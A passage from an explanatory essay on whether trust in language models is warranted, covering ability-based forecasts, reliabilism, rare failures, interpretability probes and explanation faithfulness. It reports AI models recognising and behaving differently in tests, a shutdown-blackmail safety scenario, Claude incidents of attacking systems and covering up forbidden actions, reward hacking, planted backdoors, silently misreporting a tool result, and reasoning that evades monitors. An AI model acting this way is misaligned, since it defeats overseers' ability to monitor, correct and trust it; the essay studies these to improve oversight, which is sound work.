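For each model, they then trained a predictor that used only the 19 numbers for each question. They compared it with a predictor based on the question's words and with a language model they had fine-tuned to make the same forecasts. The table shows how often each predictor would give a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50, as would a predictor based only on the model's average mark.

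| Source of the questions | 19 ratings | Words in the question | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, even though they took four seconds to train and the fine-tuned model took 300 hours. Their probabilities were off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. The predictor based on words did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because words that indicate a hard question in one benchmark can mislead in another.

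These results show that people can make useful forecasts without access to a model's weights or training data. The forecasts are still too weak for a user who needs to be nearly certain about a single answer, and they were worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to a shortage of questions in their collection that were hard enough for the best models. That problem has probably grown, since current models are much stronger and would fail even fewer of the questions, leaving less to learn from. The researchers suggest adding harder questions and extending the scales beyond 5.

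*Nature* published a later version of the study in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. *ADeLe*, a summary on Microsoft's website, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models like GPT-4o, including on unfamiliar tasks. The 2025 paper also gives a figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that figure is for familiar tasks and measures how well the predictor ranks questions, not the share of forecasts that were right.

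One of the ratings is GPT-4o's estimate of how unusual a question is, and hence how likely a model is to have memorised the answer. Published training data could improve this rating, because researchers could search a fully open model's data for similar questions instead of relying on an estimate.

### Computational reliabilism

A system's good record may not justify believing its next answer if nobody can follow how the system reached it. Philosophers faced this problem with computer simulations before language models. A simulation of an epidemic involves more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that scientists can still be justified in believing its results. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that produces true results most of the time.

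An example borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman compares reliable and unreliable espresso machines. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too, as long as the same machine "remains at one's disposal", whereas a good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck. This difference matters even if the customer doesn't know how the machine works.

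Someone still has to find out which simulations are reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
- agreement between models that make different assumptions
- the past successes and failures of the methods used
- the judgement of experts

Researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with two very different models, one of individual people and one of whole populations. The models closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, although one predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would fall ill. Their agreement is a reason to trust the predicted date of the peak, which evidently doesn't depend on the details of either model.

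Each of these checks supports the simulation only if the check is itself reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit that they can't say where the chain of justification ends. Durán and Pozzi object to explaining one model with another because someone must then justify the second model. A similar objection therefore applies to these checks.

Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It treats reliability as a system's tendency to give true answers over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, and denies that reliability is "merely a matter of track record". A past record is only one kind of evidence for this tendency. Others include how the developers collected their data, whether they built established scientific knowledge into the system, and whether other researchers have criticised and repeated the results. *Epistemology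 gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another: whether a person and an AI system do better together than separately.

To check that the network that picked out criminals by their faces hadn't simply memorised the photographs, its makers retrained it with random labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't. Durán still considers it an unreliable source of beliefs about crime, because nothing in criminology or psychology supports the idea that a person's face shows whether they are a criminal.

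This makes computational reliabilism more plausible, but also more dependent on disclosure than it first appears. Outsiders can't assess how a company collected its data if the company keeps this secret. The theory still requires much of what Hays called knowledge of origin, even though it doesn't require an account of the model's internal workings.

The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* objects that the indicators of reliability are unclear, and that acting on a result may require stricter standards than believing it. Durán concedes that the indicators can conflict and that he has no general way to weigh them. Two careful people could therefore examine the same language model and disagree about whether it is reliable, and the theory would give them no way to settle the disagreement.

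### Running the model and looking inside it

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) makes the bolder claim that black-box interaction is necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. By black-box interaction he means being able to run a model at will on any input, without seeing inside it. Like Jacovi and Miller, he treats trust as trust in a contract, and he argues that people should state every contract as a measurable property of the model's behaviour. Someone who can run the model on any data can measure any such property, and so can decide whether to trust the model without looking inside it.

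Shen calls what people gather in this way "behaviour certificates". Each consists of a piece of evidence and a conclusion about how the model behaves. For instance, if a model classifies a photograph correctly when it is upright but not when it is rotated, the model will probably misclassify other rotated photographs too. Shen wants experts to prepare certificates and laypeople to judge them, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury. Someone still has to run the model to produce the evidence, but the layperson doesn't.

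He argues that interpretability is not sufficient, and compares relying on it alone to approving a drug because its mechanism looks promising, without a clinical trial. He also quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users of a program: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." For some programs, nobody can work out the behaviour in general by reading the code.

The argument that running the model is enough works if the user can get the right data, but often she can't. A hospital may run a diagnostic model all day, but it can't test the model on next year's patients, so it has to judge from this year's. Shen himself distinguishes these situations. A user with plenty of cases of the kind the contract covers can estimate how well the model satisfies it, but if she lacks them, she has to infer this from other cases, and it is no longer obvious that she can do without evidence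 from inside the model.

He also accepts that such evidence can be useful, especially for finding faults with little data. For example, researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons that often appear with it. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier may have trouble with sauce shown without a spoon, even if they haven't tested it on a thousand more photographs.

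Shen claims that running the model is necessary, but he accepts that people can judge a simple model on a simple contract by inspection alone. He says only that inspection stops working on many real problems, which is hard to dispute for language models. His case against interpretability is therefore strongest as a claim that a model's behaviour should be the final test, since a theory of how the model works has to agree with what it does.

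### Rare failures

A record of success provides only weak evidence about failures that are rare. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer in n independent tests. If its true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3 / n

A model that gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests could still plausibly have a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If the model answers 100 million questions a day, that would be 30,000 dangerous answers.

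Other industries have stricter targets. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed a software architect for driver-assistance systems who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the same formula, showing this from a record alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single car. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years, and in principle the test would have to start again whenever the software changed.

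Unpredictability is defined as an average over all cases, so it can hide rare, dangerous failures. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. A predictor that gives every answer the same 0.0001 chance of being dangerous has a Brier loss of only 0.0001, even though it can't tell which answers are dangerous. Researchers could measure the harm done instead of counting mistakes, but the predictor would still need examples of dangerous answers to learn from.

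Defenders can reply that testers don't have to wait for rare failures to happen by chance. They can search for inputs that cause such failures, which Casper and colleagues found is easier with access to the weights. Durán can also point to evidence other than the record. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave some patients massive overdoses because of software errors. Its software hadn't been thoroughly validated, its error messages were cryptic and it had no independent safety mechanism. By Durán's criteria, the machine was unreliable however many patients it had treated without incident. But to know this beforehand, someone would have needed information about how the manufacturer built and tested it.

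Organisations can also limit the damage a failure does. Bosch and colleagues found that some base their trust on containment, which means restricting what an AI system can do. A bank that let a model draft payments but not send them would be trusting the restriction more than the model.

### Changed conditions and silent updates

Even a long record of success in one place may not predict how well a system will work in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was reportedly successful in the United States. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán takes this to show that a system can be reliable locally without being reliable everywhere. That is a fair reply, but a hospital in a third country still needs to know beforehand whether the system will be reliable there.

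Sometimes using a model changes the conditions that made it accurate. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. This was statistically correct, but doctors had been treating these patients differently from the others. If a hospital had sent them home because of this prediction, it would have removed the care that probably kept them safe. Nobody could have found this danger from the model's past accuracy, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk might have noticed it.

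Good validity predictors somewhat reduce this problem. Results on new benchmarks show that predictors based on ratings of a question's demands carry over better than those based on its wording. Users can also decline to rely on a model when a question is unlike any in its record. This makes the validity envelope smaller but safer, provided that someone can recognise such questions.

Updates change the model itself. In Goldman's example, the espresso machine must remain at the customer's disposal. Durán and Formanek expect a simulation to settle into a stable form eventually, and Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. A company that replaces a model without telling its users breaks all of these assumptions, and the old record then describes a model the users no longer have.

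One solution is to keep the model fixed. People who download an open-weight model can do this, and companies can promise customers access to a named version. Otherwise someone has to repeat the tests after every update. Running all 16,108 of Zhou's questions each time would be slow and expensive, but the researchers got nearly the same ability profiles from a much smaller selection. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose smaller test sets. A small test may still miss a change that affects only a few kinds of question, and users who don't know when updates happen can't time their tests well.

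Customers may also keep trusting a model after an update because the company's earlier updates went well. Shen would call this trust in people rather than in the AI, a subject he mostly leaves aside. Such trust can be reasonable, but it is a judgement about the company's practices and incentives, and tests of the previous model can't establish whether that judgement is right.

### Models that respond differently to tests

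Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during those tests. The cars had an excellent test record because it covered only the conditions in which their emissions were low. A language model's test record could be misleading in the same way if the model responded differently to questions that look like part of a test. Training could produce this difference without the developer intending it. More tests of the same kind would then make people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

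Zhou's scales don't address this problem, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model can have the knowledge to give safe medical advice and fail to use it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the study's co-authors, discusses extending the method to such tendencies and expects this to be useful for safety. But people would have to estimate a tendency from behaviour too, and the estimate would be wrong if the model behaved differently in tests than in use.

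On Shen's account, the mistake is to draw conclusions from the wrong inputs. If a model responds differently to tests and to real requests, the inputs must differ. He recommends testing directly on the cases that the contract covers, which here means using real requests, or copies with nothing in the input that marks them as tests. Researchers caught Volkswagen's cars in a similar way, by measuring their exhaust on the road. Companies can also keep checking a model's answers after release, since those answers come from actual use rather than a test.

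Both methods work well for common situations that do little harm. They are less helpful with a model that would misbehave only in rare, high-stakes situations, such as when it could disable the software that monitors it. Nobody can collect many real examples of this, and waiting for one could be disastrous. The client of von Eschenbach's broker similarly lacks the relevant evidence until the price of coal goes up.

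Goldwasser and colleagues set a firmer limit by proving that questioning a model can't reveal some planted behaviour, so being able to run a model at will is not always sufficient for trust. How much this matters depends on the contract. A bank's tests may show quite well how its model treats ordinary applicants, who will almost never trigger the hidden behaviour by accident, but they can't show that the model will turn down a fraudster who knows the trigger. The same paper shows that inspecting the weights can also fail to reveal planted behaviour.

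## Predicting behaviour from what a model encodes

Few of a language model's mistakes come from sabotage, and many of the ordinary ones leave traces in its activations. A common example is hallucination, in which a model makes something up, such as a court case or a scientific paper. An invented case can read exactly like a real one, so a lawyer can't identify it from the answer alone. But if the model's activations differ between real and invented cases, someone who understood the difference could warn her.

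An account of a model's internals counts as predictive understanding only if it meets three conditions. It must identify something the model represents, such as whether a person's name is familiar. Researchers must show that changing this representation changes the model's behaviour, since the two might merely be correlated. The account must also predict behaviour in new cases better than people could by asking the model questions and grading its answers, because asking and grading usually takes much less work.

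### Flagging invented facts with a probe

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of one property:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network while it processes a token. The probe has its own list of weights, w, and a constant, b. The dot again means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the logistic function, σ, turns the total, including b, into a probability. Suppose a model has only two activations, which are 2 and 1 as it writes a date, and the probe has w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe estimates a probability of about 0.73 that the date is invented. Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged.

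In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. They asked five open-weight models for detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled the ones it couldn't confirm. The researchers trained their probes on these labels. Each item's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last two digits might be wrong.

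They compared the probes with methods that measure uncertainty in the model's output. One of these, semantic entropy, is calculated by sampling ten continuations of the same text, grouping them by meaning, and computing −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of continuations in each group. The result is 0 if all ten give the year 1962, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if half give 1962 and half give 1964. Token entropy is the same calculation applied to the model's probabilities for the next token.

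The table gives results for a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. It shows how often each method would score an invented item higher than a real one or, for trivia and mathematics, a wrong answer higher than a right one. Guessing would give 0.50. For the last column, the researchers also adjusted the model slightly during training, using LoRA.

| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Probe | Probe with LoRA |
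|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, various subjects | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long, medical | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions came from collections that the researchers had not used for training, so the probes had evidently learned more than which names are obscure. The output-based methods probably do badly on long answers because a sentence can continue truthfully in many ways. A biography might next mention any of a scientist's prizes, so semantic entropy is high even if every version is true. The output-based methods are at less of a disadvantage on short questions. With a smaller Llama model, token entropy did slightly better on trivia than the plain probe (0.94 against 0.92).

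These probes are validity predictors that use activations. On long answers, they clearly beat tests that don't look inside the model, but they are still not accurate enough to rely on. At a threshold where the best probe wrongly flagged 10% of the real items in long answers, it caught 72% of the invented ones. At those rates, in a legal memo with 80 real items and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 of the invented items and wrongly flag 8 real ones. The lawyer would still have to check everything, because any of the roughly six it missed could get her into trouble.

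Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score got too high and having it say that it didn't know. The answers it did give were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method is not ready for practical use.

Some of the errors may be in the labels. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but also wrongly marked about 16% of the correct items. The probes mainly target invented items, and many false statements contain none. If a model writes that a real chemist was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the chemist and the academy both exist, but the connection between them is false.

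### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a postmark shows where a letter was posted, but the recipient may never look at it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that researchers can often read several different descriptions of the same situation from one set of activations. A probe can't show which of them, if any, the model relies on. Probe results can also depend on how researchers describe the situation. For a model trained on the board game Othello, results differed depending on whether researchers described the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, although the two descriptions contain the same information.

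If a probe only has to give a warning, it may not matter whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A barometer forecasts storms quite well, although moving its needle doesn't cause them. But the needle also falls when a hiker carries the barometer up a mountain in perfect weather. Someone who knows why low air pressure goes with storms can foresee this false alarm, which the barometer's record alone wouldn't reveal. A probe may fail in the same way when people use the model for something new, so researchers also want to know how the activations affect the model's behaviour.

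### Changing the activations

To find out, they change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. Usually they add a multiple of some direction v to the activations:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. The direction can come from a probe or, as with a persona vector, from the difference between two sets of activations.

Obeso and colleagues cite two groups that found such directions for familiar and unfamiliar names. One of them, Ferrando and colleagues (2025), strengthened the direction for unfamiliar names, and the model declined to answer questions about famous people. When they strengthened the direction for familiar names, the model made up facts about people who don't exist. This is good evidence that the representation affects whether the model answers.

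Such experiments need controls, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction. If a change has no effect, the model may still use the representation, since another component may have compensated for it. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), examines how to use the connections between a representation and later parts of the network to predict which changes will affect behaviour.

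### Features and circuits

Like persona vectors, probes and interventions can only test properties that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into parts without anyone choosing the parts first. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

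The d's are the directions, and each f is the strength of its feature. Training reduces the difference between the two sides plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, so most f's end up at zero. Suppose the activations are (8, 6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could represent the activations as 8 times the first direction plus 6 times the second, so the f's sum to 14, or as 10 times the third, so they sum to 10. The penalty favours the single feature, which may well be easier to interpret.

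Researchers developed this approach because individual neurons, each of which produces one of the activations, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Features are unlabelled, so a person or, often, another language model suggests a description of each one based on the texts that activate it most strongly. This description may be wrong. The dictionary can also lack a concept the model uses, and the sum of its features only approximates the model's activations.

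Circuit tracing goes further and estimates how features affect one another and the output. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one question with arrows from its words to features and from features to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study when Claude 3.5 Haiku hallucinates. They found a group of features that by default push the model towards saying it can't answer. Features for familiar names suppress this group. When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model named his sport because the default was suppressed. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, the model declined to answer because the default remained. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a familiar name, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

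This account suggests that a model is likely to hallucinate about names that are familiar enough to suppress the default but about which it has learned little else. If so, it should be more likely to hallucinate when asked about a well-known researcher's lesser-known papers than when asked about a complete stranger. People can test that prediction without access to the activations, and an explanation that leads to such predictions is more useful than a diagram of one answer.

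Lindsey and colleagues say their circuit-tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that even then it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing. The questions it worked on may also be simpler than the rest, so the mechanisms researchers find in them may be a poor guide to how a model handles the questions a nurse or lawyer asks.

### Translating activations into text

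The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trained a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, but this requires examples whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need such examples.

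Their tool consists of two copies of the model under study, adapted for different jobs. One receives a set of activations and writes a description. The other receives only this description and tries to reconstruct the activations. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activations mean. The researchers therefore count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and train both copies to reduce the error:

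error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, and the bars denote the sum of the squared differences. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If the average guess has an error of 0.10 and the tool has an error of 0.03, the tool accounts for 1 − 0.03/0.10 = 70% of the variation. In practice, the trained tools account for 60 to 80%.

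This procedure does not require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. The researchers started the training with ordinary summaries, which kept the text readable. They tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

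The researchers then tested whether the descriptions reflect anything that affects behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half of the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

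Adding the word "mouse" might make the word more likely, whatever the model was planning. Another experiment is more convincing because the edit did not mention any particular answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions before the conversation contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

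The descriptions also contain many false statements, and training did not make these noticeably rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about what the model intends or suspects.

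#### Uses in testing and auditing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing to suggest that the scenario might be artificial, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

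The researchers can't verify this directly, so they checked whether such descriptions appear where they would expect them. The descriptions were more common in safety tests than in real conversations, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. The tool flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, and both were about designing tests for AI. If the method works, it helps with models that behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A good test result is weaker evidence about ordinary use when the activations suggest that the model recognised the test.

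In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word, as though the user were a native speaker. One question mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and eventually found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The activations helped them decide what to look for, but they could confirm the cause only by checking the training data.

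It is less clear how often the tool predicts behaviour better than an external test. In some evaluations, the tool had to recover facts such as a user's occupation from the activations, but the researchers say a language model that could read the full conversation would probably do well on all of these tasks. Their strongest comparison is an audit of a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents with the tool found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents using other methods, and could do so without the model's training data.

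Descriptions are also a good source of hypotheses for slower methods to test. For example, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. One could then test whether the model reports the tool's result more faithfully for sums it can't do without the tool, as this explanation would predict. The tool's answer was wrong in this case, but a user who wants a record of tool results would still want to know what it returned.

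### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples, tides and rockets. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts as well as Kepler has also learned something like Newton's law.

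They trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error at all. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this easy to calculate from the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravity, the force doubles if either mass doubles and falls to a quarter if the distance doubles. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and three did not include the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

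The researchers found something similar with models that had learned to choose legal moves in Othello. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the models often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models seem to have learned little about the board beyond what they needed to choose the next move.

An astronomer who only wants to predict more orbits of the same kind could safely rely on the first model's record. But an engineer who adapted the model to calculate the forces on a spacecraft would get nonsense, and she could not have foreseen this from its excellent record. The best argument for wanting to know what a model encodes is that the same behaviour can come from a general law or from a collection of rules of thumb, and the difference may show only when conditions change.

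The result is also discouraging for people who hope to find such an account. Newton's law is useful because one short formula covers every planet. If a model applies different rules to different samples, a complete account may be a very long list, and knowing some of the rules may be little help in predicting a case that falls under another. Forecasts would then be reliable only for cases similar to those researchers had already examined, which is also a weakness of relying on a record.

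Vafa and colleagues tested how the model extends what it has learned to new tasks, and did not look for the law of gravitation in its activations. They showed that the model does not use the law when it learns about forces, but some trace of the law could still exist inside it. Their model was also small and trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model is trained on text that includes physics textbooks. The failure is not inevitable, since in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered the law from a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study that set out to explain the failure, also connects what a model learns about the world with the assumptions in its design.

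### Changes of aim in interpretability

Some of the strongest doubts about interpretability come from people who work on it. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of requests than probes that used the activations directly. If researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, converting the activations into features may just lose information.

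In December 2025 the same team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully understand how networks function. It now chooses practical problems and measures whether its methods help to solve them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers can very easily fool themselves, and that an objective task helps them find out whether an insight is true. Under this approach, researchers must compare even a persuasive explanation of a circuit with simpler methods on the same task, much as the test at the start of this section requires.

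One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. That may be true of basic science, but it doesn't help someone who must decide this year whether to trust a model.

Others think the pessimism is premature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that recent breakthroughs put the field on the right track, though he worries that AI is advancing faster. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Some of that evidence came from an image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size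 and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if he is right, understanding each neuron would not by itself be enough to predict what billions of connections between them will do. A June 2026 note from Anthropic still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its aims considerably over the year to December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long tried to understand models completely by breaking them down into parts, but a full account has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more manageable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools while people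 use its models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

This change is partly because developers have relied on models' written reasoning to notice problems, and that reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's team is also investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things it was not allowed to do. The text alone may not show what led to such behaviour.

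Monitoring a model requires only part of the understanding that earlier researchers hoped for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens, without a full account of how the model plans it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. An operator could use such a probe to stop an agent before it does damage. The probe is much less useful for deciding beforehand whether to give the agent access to a payroll system, because it detects behaviour that has already begun.

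### Who can look inside a model

All these methods use activations, which only someone who can run the weights can record. Obeso and colleagues could do their work because Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral publish weights, though none of these companies had published the full training data for the models studied. The researchers also needed labelled examples, but they could make these themselves. Independent researchers therefore need some disclosure to predict behaviour in this way, though not necessarily of the training data. As the Russian answers show, researchers can see from the activations that something is wrong, but they may need the training data to find out what caused it.

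Even with access to the weights, researchers would need a great deal of computing power to translate the activations of a trillion-weight model into text, because the method used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues involves training one full copy of the model and most of another. The team has released its code and finished tools for several popular open models, so other researchers don't have to repeat the training for those models. Anthropic has also released the J++ lens, which uses less computing power and lists the concepts a model represents at each stage of its calculation. In Anthropic's tests, reported in its *Circuits Updates* (2026), the lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version did.

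People who use a closed model have one way to check its answers for invented facts without the developer's help. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could also flag invented facts in text that another model had written, and usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. A law firm could therefore run a closed model's answers through an open-weight model and probe the activations there. This works less well when the closed model is larger than the open-weight one, probably because the smaller model has not learned some of the facts it would need. The method also can't explain why the closed model invented something, because it gives the firm no information about how that model works.

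For everything else, outsiders depend on the developer for access. Anthropic can study Claude's activations and training data, while the public has to rely on its claim that the monitors work. If the monitors got worse, most users would not notice and would trust the model as much as before, so their trust would not be warranted by Jacovi and Miller's standard. Auditors with white-box access could test the monitors by getting the model to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitors respond. They would not need the training data for this.

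## Whether explanations help people trust correctly

Few people who rely on a language model will see its activations. A nurse who asks about a dosage gets an answer, perhaps with a short explanation and some links. Even if other people understand the model well, her trust is warranted only if she receives information that would be different if the model were worse. Researchers have therefore tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, and whether they help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

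### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, judged explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how well someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does give that answer, its explanation, though false, is a good guide to its behaviour.

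The researchers had a model answer a yes-or-no question and explain its answer. Language models then wrote ten related questions. People used the explanation to predict the model's answer to each new question, skipping any for which the explanation implied no answer. The researchers then asked the model the questions and measured the share of predictions that were right, which they call precision.

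In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it is not hard to find. If such an explanation implied answers to eight of the ten questions and the model gave six of those answers, the explanation's precision would be 6/8, or 75%.

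On these questions, precision averaged about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise, with a correlation of about 0.02.

Precision doesn't show how much an explanation helps, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured the share of an observer's mistakes that the explanation removes:

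gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the explanations have removed 6 of 20 mistakes, a gain of 30%. The researchers tested 18 newer models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as questions about two patients who differed in only one or two details. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' mistakes, depending on the model.

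They also found that 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car run over four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

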